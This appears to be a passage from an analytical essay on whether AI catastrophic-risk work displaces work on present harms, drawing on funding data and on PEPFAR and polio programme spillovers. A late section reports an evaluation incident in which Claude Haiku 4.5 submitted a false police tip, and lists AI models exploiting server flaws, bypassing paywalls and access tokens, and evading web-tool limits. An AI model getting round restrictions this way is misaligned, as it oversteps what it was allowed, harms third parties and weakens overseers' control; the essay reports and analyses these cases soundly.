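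The best-known private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. It also funds policy work and the training of researchers, so its total spending on AI risk is larger.

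Britain has made one of the largest commitments of any government. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has a budget of about £66 million a year. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with contributions from other governments, companies and charities.

AI companies probably spend more on safety research than any of these, but they don't usually publish the amount, and their promises are not a reliable guide to it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent systems, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Company safety budgets are also hard to divide between the two agendas, because the same staff may work on both.

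The largest announcement close to the present-harms side came from Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations that includes the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 they committed $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, to work on AI in areas such as democracy, education, culture and labour, though not all of that work is about harm. Several of the same foundations had joined a pledge of more than $200 million in November 2023, a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. There is no sign in these two pledges that talk of extinction was taking money from work on present harms, though some of the money may be grants that the foundations would have made anyway.

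Regulators that deal with present harms also cost money, but nobody counts their budgets as AI funding. In Britain the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had a total budget of about £17 million in 2024, roughly a quarter of the AI Security Institute's. The government had frozen the commission's budget at that level in 2016, seven years before it set up the institute, so the institute's funding did not cause the freeze. A defender of the distraction claim could still reply that, without warnings about superintelligence, ministers might have given the commission some of the £66 million they found for AI. As with Rwanda, that depends on whether they would have provided the money at all.

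### Do the donors overlap?

Funding one agenda can reduce funding for the other only if both draw on the same pool of money. Among private donors, the pools are mostly separate. The foundations in Humanity AI have long paid for work on civil rights, journalism and labour, and there is little reason to think Moskovitz and Tuna would have given their fortune to those causes if they had never heard of AI risk.

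Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention, vaccines and the welfare of farm animals. If its spending on AI risk displaces anything, it probably displaces these causes. Srinivasan's joke about malaria nets and the robot apocalypse was therefore more accurate than the usual version of the distraction claim. Comparing the funder's health and AI grants in dollars, year by year, could test this. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the value of the fortune behind both, because a fall in share prices could shrink the health grants just as easily.

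A few donors belong to both camps. The Packard Foundation is a member of Humanity AI, and in 2023 it also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies set up to support outside research on the dangers of advanced models. A programme officer at such a foundation could face a choice between the two. But the fund began with only about $10 million from all its donors, so Packard's contribution can't have displaced much.

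Government budgets overlap more. A science ministry usually has one allocation for AI research, and when Britain's institute said in 2025 that it would no longer concentrate on bias, it was deciding how to use money it already had. Company budgets overlap most. If a company moves six engineers from testing a hiring product for discrimination to testing a new model for deception, the first task loses exactly what the second gains. Outsiders would not see the move, so displacement is hardest to measure inside companies, where it is most likely to be happening.

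The pools may soon change size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The Center for Global Development's estimate of new giving from the AI boom, $37 billion to $100 billion a year, is far larger than any sum in the last few paragraphs, and even a small fraction of it would change the balance between the agendas. If new donors gave $1 billion a year to work on catastrophic risk and the Humanity AI foundations kept to their $100 million, the foundations' share of the combined total would be about 9%, but the people they fund would have lost no money. Those people might still lose staff to better-paid jobs elsewhere, or lose the attention of ministers.

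The record of HIV aid suggests two ways the money could still move. Population aid stayed flat for 13 years while the aid total that included it quadrupled, so a cause without enthusiastic donors may get nothing from a boom. But other governments' HIV funding halved while the United States carried a growing share of the cost. If foundations behave the same way, some that now support both agendas may decide that catastrophic risk has enough wealthy donors, and put their money into discrimination and labour rights.

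## Staff and services: the evidence from HIV and polio programmes

A vertical programme can take resources other than money from general services, or add to them. Researchers have looked for effects on staff, equipment and patients' use of care in two very large programmes, PEPFAR and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which began in 1988.

### How a programme drains or builds general services

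Disease programmes can weaken general health services simply by hiring their staff. According to *Integration of HIV Care with Primary Health Care Services*, HIV clinics in Kenya had better equipment than general clinics and rewarded their workers better. *Did PEPFAR investments result in health system strengthening?* (Luboga, Stover and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of medical graduates from Mbarara University in Uganda, which found that more than half worked for HIV organisations, although no more than 7% of the country's people had the virus.

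A programme can also use up the time of people it does not hire. PEPFAR's partners in Uganda sent their figures to a private American contractor, which kept them separate from the health ministry's records. In data that Luboga and colleagues collected from more than 300 health facilities, the share keeping separate medical records for HIV rose from 52% in 2005 to 79% in 2011, and the share with a separate HIV pharmacy from 13% to 24%. Polio campaigns take staff time more visibly, because workers leave their posts.

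The benefits come partly through equipment. PEPFAR began investing heavily in laboratories in 2006 and spent more than $440 million on them over the following years. According to *Increased utilisation of PEPFAR-supported laboratory services by non-HIV patients in Tanzania*, people without HIV made growing use of the PEPFAR-supported laboratories there. Polio campaigns need a cold chain, meaning the refrigerators, freezers and insulated boxes that keep vaccine cold until a child receives it. A refrigerator bought for polio vaccine can also hold measles vaccine. Training for one disease can likewise be used for others.

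A disease programme can also help general services by leaving them with fewer sick people to treat. HIV drugs have kept health workers alive and reduced tuberculosis in the wider community, according to *The HIV/AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa*. A ward that no longer fills with AIDS patients has beds for others, even if the HIV programme gives the ward no money.

A programme can bring both gains and losses to the same hospital. *Impact of global health governance on country health systems* describes how HIV money in Nigeria paid for repairs to run-down buildings and for laboratory equipment, and how donors' representatives visited regularly to check on HIV care. Staff there had to keep up standards in the HIV section even when other parts of the hospital were not working well. Researchers have to compare places with more and less of a programme to find out whether the gains or the losses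 are larger, and the answer has depended heavily on which places they compared.

### PEPFAR in 90 countries

The most favourable evidence comes from Kates, Crown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing PEPFAR’s Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV*. They work at KFF and Boston University, and they compared 90 countries that PEPFAR supported with 67 low- and middle-income countries that received little or nothing from it. They estimate these differences between what happened from 2004 to 2022 and what they would have expected without PEPFAR:

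| Outcome in supported countries | Level in 2004 | Estimated effect | Effect as a share of the 2004 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes, per 1,000 people | 10.5 | −2.5 | −23.4% |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 live births | 78.9 | −30.0 | −38.0% |
| Maternal deaths, per 100,000 live births | 409.8 | −119.1 | −29.1% |
| Children vaccinated against measles | 77.5% | +7.0 points | +9.0% |
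| Children with three doses of diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | 78.0% | +8.9 points | +11.4% |

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. Suppose child deaths fall from 80 to 50 per 1,000 births in the supported countries and from 30 to 20 in the others. The falls are 30 and 10, so the programme's estimated effect is 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Kates and colleagues also adjusted for starting conditions, including income, fertility, schooling, HIV rates and health spending.

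In that example, however, deaths fell by nearly the same proportion in both groups, 38% in one and 33% in the other. The absolute fall was larger in the supported countries largely because they had more deaths to prevent. The real figures look similar. On KFF's charts, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from about 115 in 1990 to about 40 in 2022 in the supported countries, a fall of 65%, and from about 45 to about 18 in the comparison countries, a fall of 60%.

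The gap was also closing before PEPFAR existed. Between 1990 and 2004 the child death rate in the supported countries fell by about 36 per 1,000, more than it fell in the comparison countries from 1990 to 2022. By 2022 the rate in the supported countries had fallen by roughly another 39. If PEPFAR caused 30 of those 39, everything else caused a fall of only 9 in 18 years, a quarter of the fall in the previous 14. That might be true of a country where AIDS was about to kill many more children, but it is hard to believe as an average for 90 countries.

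Kates and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways their data do not capture. They also cite published work on the years up to 2018 that used logarithms, which comes closer to comparing percentage falls, and found similar results. This only partly answers the concern. The Global Fund opened two years before PEPFAR money began to flow, and adjusting for other donors' spending at the start cannot remove the effect of money that arrived later. The main model also begins in 2002, which leaves only two years before PEPFAR to check whether the two groups were following similar trends.

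Some of the fall in deaths was PEPFAR's intended effect rather than a spillover, because the all-cause figure includes deaths from AIDS and the child figure includes children who caught HIV from their mothers. Vaccination is a better test of spillover because HIV treatment does not vaccinate anyone against measles. Here too the supported countries had more room to improve, since the comparison countries were already vaccinating 85% to 90% of their children. But if PEPFAR had stripped clinics of staff in most of the countries it supported, vaccination there would probably have fallen further behind, and on average it caught up.

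The timing is another reason to doubt the explanation, though not the gains themselves. PEPFAR's managers initially concentrated on HIV, and Congress made stronger health systems an explicit aim only when it renewed the programme in 2008. Yet 22 of the 38 percentage points in the child mortality estimate came between 2004 and 2008. There was almost no gain in vaccination after 2018. The early gains are difficult to attribute to investments in general services that had barely begun. PEPFAR may simply have achieved most in the early years because its funding was growing fastest then.

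### Uganda's districts

Luboga and colleagues looked for spillovers within Uganda, where they could compare districts with the same government and national programmes. They visited all 112 district health offices and collected 92% of the monthly reports from mid-2005 to mid-2011. Because Uganda had been splitting its districts, they combined the data into the original 56. They ranked these districts by the number of people receiving HIV drugs through PEPFAR. Each district in the bottom third had at most 191 patients, and each in the top third had at least 1,437.

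PEPFAR was a huge presence. Its annual spending in Uganda rose from $147 million to $286 million, and in each year it exceeded what the government spent on health from its own funds. If a vertical programme of that size strengthened other services as a matter of course, the effect should have been visible. Luboga and colleagues found little sign of it. After they adjusted for population, sanitation, schooling and HIV rates, the top third of districts differed from the bottom third as follows:

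- 11% fewer outpatient visits by children under five;
- 22% fewer tuberculosis tests;
- 5% fewer births in health facilities;
- 6% fewer third doses of diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine;
- almost the same number of malaria tests.

The middle third fell between the other two for young children's visits (7% fewer) and tuberculosis tests (12% fewer), as one would expect if HIV work were drawing staff away. Luboga and colleagues nevertheless call the declines small and conclude that PEPFAR neither strengthened nor meaningfully changed other services. PEPFAR paid for the research, so the researchers had no obvious reason to look for bad news.

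The ranking has a weakness because it uses patient numbers rather than spending, so a populous district can rank high even if PEPFAR spends little on each patient. Luboga and colleagues ran eight versions of the vaccination analysis, some adjusting patient numbers for population, and the results changed only slightly. They did not have district budgets. They also had HIV rates only for ten large regions, so a district with an unusually severe epidemic would be given the same rate as others in its region.

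Use of services can fall because people's health improves. Parents take children to a clinic less often when the children are well, and Uganda's infant mortality dropped from 76 to 54 per 1,000 births between the surveys of 2006 and 2011. Luboga and colleagues tested this explanation by adding regional data on child deaths and underweight children to their analysis, and the gap in visits barely changed. Better health is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although regional averages could miss differences between districts. The tuberculosis result is harder to interpret. HIV drugs reduce tuberculosis, but people with HIV also need more tests for it, and some of those tests may have gone into HIV records that the district office never received.

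The Ugandan officials who ran these districts had a better opinion of PEPFAR. In *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR’s Influence on the Health System*, a companion study, many credited PEPFAR with better medical training, extra resources and closer links between HIV care and other care. Many also said it had worsened the loss of staff to outside organisations and increased the workload of those who remained. The researchers suggest that officials with very little money may welcome any large investment, whatever it does for patients. Alternatively, quality may have improved in ways that visit counts do not measure.

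A district average can also hide gains in particular clinics. *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (2012) covered 257 facilities in eight African countries. More women without HIV gave birth at the facilities with more extensive PEPFAR programmes. All 257 received support from Columbia University's own PEPFAR project, according to the university's *HIV/AIDS Programs Linked to Uptick in Babies Born in Africa*, so the researchers were assessing their own university's programme. Even if the result is right, it need not conflict with Uganda's. Women may have chosen a refurbished clinic over a shabby one nearby, in which case births would rise at the first and fall at the second, leaving the district total unchanged.

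A comparison between districts, unlike one between countries, cannot detect PEPFAR's national effects. If PEPFAR improved a national laboratory or drug supply system, every Ugandan district would benefit. If doctors left government hospitals for an organisation in the capital, the loss could affect every district too. Lordan and colleagues' comparison of aid budgets had the same limitation. Uganda's figures are therefore good evidence that districts with more HIV care did not make greater gains in other care, but weaker evidence about whether Uganda as a whole would have been better off without PEPFAR.

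### The money or the epidemic?

The studies conflict most directly on vaccination. In *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, Grépin (2012) studied HIV aid in sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010. More HIV funding was associated with gains in some maternal care, such as blood tests during pregnancy, but with lower childhood vaccination. This makes sense because HIV programmes have to test pregnant women's blood to protect their babies from HIV, but can meet all their targets without vaccinating anyone against measles. Balabanova and colleagues would call this partial strengthening.

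Kates and colleagues found the opposite for vaccination. Grépin looked only within sub-Saharan Africa, where countries have more in common than the 90 PEPFAR countries have with the 67 others, so general catching-up is less likely to have distorted the result. Uganda's districts are more alike still, and vaccination there was also slightly lower where HIV care was most extensive. It is reasonable to give these closer comparisons more weight on whether HIV work competes for health workers' time. But they cover the years up to 2011, when PEPFAR's second phase, which gave new attention to health systems, had hardly had time to work.

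*The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson 2009, published in *Demography* in 2011) also often comes up in this debate, although it does not measure HIV funding. It used 41 household surveys from 14 African countries, in which mothers reported their care in pregnancy, who attended the birth and whether their children were vaccinated. Case and Paxson compared the answers for children born between 1988 and 2005 with the share of people who had HIV in each of 119 regions.

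Care worsened most where HIV was most common. In a region where the share of people with HIV rose by ten percentage points, the chance that a trained attendant was present at a birth fell by about 14 points. In Malawi, which had a severe epidemic, the share of women receiving care during pregnancy who had a blood test fell from 54% in 1995 to 20% in 2005. Growing poverty did not seem to be the reason, because family possessions had not declined in the worst-affected regions. Mothers with HIV were slightly more likely than others to get care. Case and Paxson therefore suspected that care itself had deteriorated, either because there were fewer trained staff or because money and staff had moved to HIV patients.

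They doubted that foreign aid explained much of this. Regions with high and low HIV rates began to diverge in the mid-1990s, but HIV aid grew little before 2000, and only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving HIV drugs in 2003. If the epidemic itself was straining clinics, a programme that keeps people with HIV well could reduce that strain.

This would also complicate the results from Uganda. Districts with many patients on HIV drugs tend to have many people with HIV, so the burden of the disease, rather than the programme, could explain some of the missing visits and tests. But the finding may not be sound. FORRT's *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, an entry in a public record of attempts to repeat published research, lists one such attempt, from 2020, and it failed. The relationship with HIV rates was positive but not statistically significant.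 One failed attempt does not refute a paper based on 41 surveys, but neither side in the argument over PEPFAR should rely heavily on the paper.

### Polio campaigns

Polio campaigns affect general services differently because they are intermittent. An HIV clinic may hire a nurse permanently, whereas a polio campaign borrows her for a few days and again a month or two later. In the 1980s, supporters of eradication argued that it would benefit general services too. According to Closser (2015), in *Why using polio infrastructure to support broader health services*, many hoped that polio would be a "banner disease" that built enthusiasm for all childhood vaccines.

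In *The impact of polio eradication on routine immunization and primary health care*, Closser, Cox and colleagues (2014) tested this hope. The study had funding from the Gates Foundation, one of the initiative's largest donors. The researchers used national and regional data to look for effects on routine vaccination, care in pregnancy and attended births. They also spent about six weeks in each of eight districts in seven countries, where they interviewed staff, read clinic logs and watched campaigns.

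The statistics showed no clear average effect in either direction. In Pakistan, for example, the team ran 75 analyses. Eighteen gave statistically significant results, more than twice as many as chance would produce, but some pointed to benefits and others to harm. Globally, vaccination rose after countries began polio campaigns, but it seems to have started rising before then.

The main difficulty is that planners send the most campaigns to places where few children are vaccinated. Those places had poor services to begin with, so a simple comparison will make campaigns look harmful. The PEPFAR figures have the opposite bias, because countries that started badly had more room to improve. Closser and colleagues conclude that their numbers do not support calling polio campaigns either a boon or a disaster for general services.

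The visits to districts were more informative. Polio teams had built a worldwide system for finding children with sudden paralysis, in which officers regularly visit clinics and send samples to laboratories. In 2003 and 2004 Nepal's government added measles, neonatal tetanus and Japanese encephalitis to this system. Health workers in the study district knew how to report all of these, and a review found that the extra work had not harmed polio surveillance. In Pakistan, WHO ran polio surveillance separately and the government's own system decayed. A Pakistani official told the researchers that it had already been weak and now barely worked.

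The cold chain helped other services more easily. The study's web supplement, Closser and colleagues' *The Impact of Polio Eradication on Routine Immunization and Primary Health Care*, includes an interview with a nurse-midwife in Purba Champaran, a district of Bihar, India. Before 1995, a messenger brought vaccine from 17 kilometres away, and she held one vaccination session a month. After freezers arrived for the polio campaigns, the sessions became weekly. In all eight districts studied, polio vaccine shared refrigeration with other vaccines.

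The cost was mostly in time, and it varied enormously:

| District | Days a year that front-line workers spent on polio campaigns | Other services during campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Purba Champaran, India | 77 | Clinics stayed open, and field vaccination sessions moved to other days |
| SITE Town, Karachi, Pakistan | 55 | Some small clinics stopped routine vaccination |
| Kumbotso, Nigeria | 32 | Some vaccinators left their posts, even when the campaign did not need them |
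| Camucuio, Angola | 9–24 | Little interruption, since most campaign workers were students, farmers and other volunteers |
| South Omo, Ethiopia | 12 | Small health posts usually closed |
| Nizamabad, India | 10 | Colleagues covered for absent staff |
| Rautahat, Nepal | 8 | Some small posts stopped work on campaign Sundays |
| Rubavu, Rwanda | 3–5 | No interruption in the study district |

Closser and colleagues found harm mainly where campaigns were frequent. The table shows that frequency was not the whole reason, because Purba Champaran had the most campaign days but kept its clinics open by carefully reassigning staff. Even so, the district had fewer workers available for other care, and they were tired of campaigns. One official said of them, "Now they have closed their ears." In Kumbotso and SITE Town, where other services were poor, some parents also asked why free polio drops came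 to the door when a sick child could not get medicine.

The initiative also paid for its own staff, who spent some of their time on other work. *Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* counts 27,943 such people in ten countries in 2012. In a survey of 467 managers among them, respondents said that staff spent 46% of their time on polio and 22% on routine vaccination. This is a considerable contribution, but Nsubuga, Masiira and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of the polio eradication initiative on the operations and outcomes*, warn that polio staff probably tend to emphasise how much they help others. In some places, general services also gave polio much more help than they received from it. In Nepal, 74 WHO and UNICEF staff gave some support to general services, while more than 92,000 government workers gave time to polio.

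### When spillovers help and when they harm

The supply of health workers probably matters most. A donor can buy a freezer in months, but training a doctor takes years, so a well-funded programme in a country with few doctors will mostly take them from somewhere else. Ethiopia avoided some of this by recruiting 35,000 community health workers to strengthen HIV services, according to *Leveraging the lessons learned from financing HIV programs*. Because they worked in primary care, they could also help with malaria and maternal and child health. Uganda's HIV organisations, by contrast, hired graduates whom government hospitals also needed. Camucuio's polio campaign did little harm for a similar reason to Ethiopia's programme, because the volunteers who ran it were not leaving patients behind.

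It also matters whether other patients benefit without anyone having to make a new decision. Once a clinic has a freezer, staff will put measles vaccine in it. The polio surveillance system was just as useful in principle, but it covered other diseases only where a government or WHO office chose to add them. Separate HIV records don't help other patients, and they take up staff time every day. Donors who want to help other patients too can therefore do a lot by paying for things that clinics have to share. But shared drug supplies and records are often slow and unreliable, and PEPFAR bypassed them to treat people who would otherwise have died soon.

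Spillovers also depend on the officials who receive the programme. The best example is India, where polio persisted in 107 subdistricts even though children there had been vaccinated many times. In 2009 the government and its partners began to work on the conditions that helped the virus spread. Polio workers promoted handwashing, breastfeeding, routine vaccines and rehydration salts, and in some places the plan included new latrines and doctors for vacant posts. This was in effect the diagonal approach, adopted because vaccination rounds alone could no longer meet the polio target. Bihar deployed up to 1,500 community workers, and its routine vaccination rose strikingly. But the state had also started its own vaccination drive, and one of the people interviewed thought the polio plan had contributed to the improvement but was not its only cause.

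A government that can do this already has a working health service. Rwanda gained from its few polio campaigns partly because its clinics were good and its managers could rearrange shifts. Kumbotso and SITE Town had weak clinics, little supervision and violent unrest. They also had many campaigns, because polio survives in such places. Vertical programmes therefore tend to be most intensive where general services are least able to benefit from them and most easily disrupted. Closser explains that polio officials often neglected routine vaccination because they thought they had little time to finish eradication, and improving routine services seemed too slow. That would have been sensible if eradication had been quick, but the virus was still circulating after nearly thirty years.

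Whether a programme's benefits to other health services last depends on who pays for them after it leaves. Officials in several countries were reluctant to rely on polio's surveillance system because they expected it to end when the foreign money did. Nepal's government praised the system but had not taken it over, partly because political instability left it with more urgent problems. HIV programmes now face this problem on a larger scale. The *Uganda PEPFAR 2025 Data Release*, published by the American AIDS research foundation amfAR, reports that PEPFAR's spending in Uganda fell by $111 million, or 36%, between 2024 and 2025, and that it supported substantially fewer health workers across its programmes. If HIV organisations had been drawing nurses away from Uganda's general clinics, some should now return, provided the health ministry can afford to hire them.

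## Shared methods, institutions and laws in AI

A freezer that a clinic buys for polio vaccine can also hold measles vaccine, but a separate HIV pharmacy serves only HIV patients. People who work on AI face similar choices between shared and single-purpose research methods, public bodies that test AI models, and laws that make companies report what goes wrong.

### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* is the first large study of whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) contained both.

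Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers and linked any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

That figure doesn't show a large middle group. Roytburg and Miller give separate shares of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which combine to exactly 83.1% only if everyone counts as one or the other. Yet 51% of the 4,564 researchers had used both vocabularies somewhere in their papers, so the calculation must either leave them out or assign each to a side. Some may have used only one term from the other field, so not all of them necessarily connect the two, but the sample is less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

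Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1%, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence arises because a few researchers write papers with a great many others, and so would connect any two groups in the network.

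A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five links connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after the shuffle. This gap is real but modest, and some distance is normal because people choose co-authors who know their subject. Roytburg and Miller do not compare AI safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring specialities, and they left out preprints, in which safety researchers publish much of their newest work.

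### The same problems for different reasons

To find out what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, using lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks.

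Researchers in both fields worried, often for different reasons, that nobody can see how a model reaches its answers, that tests of models are unreliable or hard to repeat, and that governments have weak means of control. For example, an ethics researcher may want a model's answer explained so that a rejected job applicant can hold someone to account, while a safety researcher may want it explained so that engineers can find a fault before it does harm.

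Ethics and safety researchers both use autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into a form that people can analyse. Ethics researchers have used them to study bias, and safety researchers have used them to find the concepts a model works with. Autoencoders are the closest equivalent in AI research to the clinic's freezer, because anyone who builds and publishes one helps both groups.

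Other methods are still used mostly in one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no safety papers that involved affected people in designing a system, which ethics researchers often do. They found no ethics papers on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct, which safety researchers have studied closely. An auditor of hiring software that writes out its reasoning could check that reasoning for mentions of an applicant's race or age.

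The wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. They did not study funding or goals that may be impossible to reconcile. Together with the co-authorship figures, their results suggest that the fields waste effort more than they take it from each other. A method that one field has may go unused in the other or be reinvented there.

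### Britain's institute drops bias

A public institute that tests companies' models could be a shared laboratory in a more literal sense. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore every kind of risk, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Meyer (2025), in Fortune, describes the institute as mainly concerned with chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control of a superintelligent system, with some attention to misinformation and bias.

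On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the UK technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. His department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

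That competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, less than 1% of the institute's annual budget. A grant competition also cannot replace an institute whose staff have companies' permission to examine their models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

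Kyle's letter mentions danger from the models themselves only near the end, whereas one would expect the new remit to give more room to loss of control if advocates of the catastrophic-risk agenda had pushed bias out. His main addition was a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so the government kept the present harms it saw as security matters and dropped others. The government also removed the word "safety", the catastrophic-risk field's usual name for itself.

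The government's own priorities explain the change better. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* notes that Kyle announced it three days after an international AI summit in Paris and said it would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive caution about AI. The parliamentary statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), gives national security, protection from crime and economic growth as the reasons. The AI Now Institute, which works on present harms, also blamed a turn towards defence and national security, not concern about extinction.

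The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the institute's defenders. The parliamentary statement describes security as what the team had "always focussed on", and Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted on much the same. If they are right, work on bias was marginal from the start in an institute that the government founded largely because of extreme risks, so it was easy to drop. But without warnings about those risks, neither the institute nor its work on bias would probably have existed.

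The British government could have kept both subjects at the institute. Bristow and colleagues recommend "holistic institutions", in which separate teams handle separate concerns. A bias team could have used the access to models that its colleagues had already negotiated, just as a tuberculosis patient can use a laboratory that an HIV grant has paid for. But whoever is in charge has to allow this kind of sharing, and the British minister decided not to.

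### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It wrote that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

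The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They criticised the company for the delay. "Unsolved cases involve real victims," they said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

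Two days after telling the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the incidents into four groups:

- exploiting a simple software flaw to run commands on someone else's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
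- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects in the real world were minimal.

The false tip is a present harm, though a small one. If the site's filter had let it through, detectives might have spent time on an invented witness, and a grieving family might have heard that there was a new lead. The company could have caused that harm whatever happens with superintelligence, and a police force is entitled to complain about it now.

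The same report also bears on catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. People who fear an AI takeover expect a much more capable system to treat human limits in the same way. The cases of unpaid data, in which the model got past an obstacle, are better evidence for this than the police tip in Philadelphia, where the instructions left a gap. None of the cases shows that a model was trying to gain power, and a careless assistant can also get round a paywall.

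Both camps can learn most from how long Anthropic took to tell the police. It was running the test, owned the model and had the records, yet it took 81 days. A company that takes so long to deal with a false statement to detectives may also be slow to notice a model that is hiding something more dangerous. People harmed in ordinary use, where nobody is running a test, have even less reason to expect prompt help.

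Anthropic has changed its training and has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Better monitoring would help both agendas, whatever the motive for building it.

### What the state laws would have caught

Anthropic published that report voluntarily, but American states have begun to require companies to disclose some dangers. California has separate laws for catastrophes and for present harms, and the New York law in the table resembles the one on catastrophes.

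| Law | Harm it covers | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state emergency services office, usually within 15 days | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
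| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | Similar large-scale harm | Publish safety protocols, and report incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| SB 243, California (signed October 2025) | Suicide, self-harm and harm to children from companion chatbots | Tell users who might be misled that they are talking to software, have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors to take breaks | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

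A companion chatbot is a program that acts as a friend or partner over many conversations. New York has had a law on these chatbots since November 2025.

None of the three laws in the table would have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false tip involved neither, and Claude was not acting as a companion.

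Legislators have a reason to set a high threshold for reporting AI incidents, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But a high threshold excludes near misses, and officials who rely on a register that records only injuries will learn of problems late. Smallpox managers collected weekly reports even when there were no cases, to find outbreaks while they were small.

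California also requires a company that makes both an advanced model and a companion chatbot to report to two separate offices. The company must report critical safety incidents to the emergency services office and, from July 2027, tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services. An official at either office could miss a pattern across the two sets of reports, such as a new model that both evades its developer's monitoring and encourages distressed users to hide their plans from their families. Uganda's health facilities had a similar problem when they kept HIV records apart from other patients' records.

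Incident reporting is still the tool that could most easily serve both agendas. A single register could be used to record a discriminatory hiring decision, a false police tip and an AI system's escape from a test environment, and to route each report to the right regulator. Nepal's polio surveillance was extended to measles in much the same way. A legislature would need to fund staff to read the reports.

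### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Outside evaluation is more like a laboratory, which can run many kinds of test. To look for discrimination, an evaluator might send a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. To look for deception, the evaluator might give the model a chance to break a rule when it appears that nobody is watching. The evaluator needs much the same things from the company for both tests: access to the model, records of its behaviour and permission to publish.

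An outside check can also improve a company's own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. While preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found one case that its first search had missed. Anyone could use such records to look for other harms, but METR specialises in dangerous capabilities. Evaluators follow their remits, as Britain's institute did, so what they test depends on who funds them and for what purpose.

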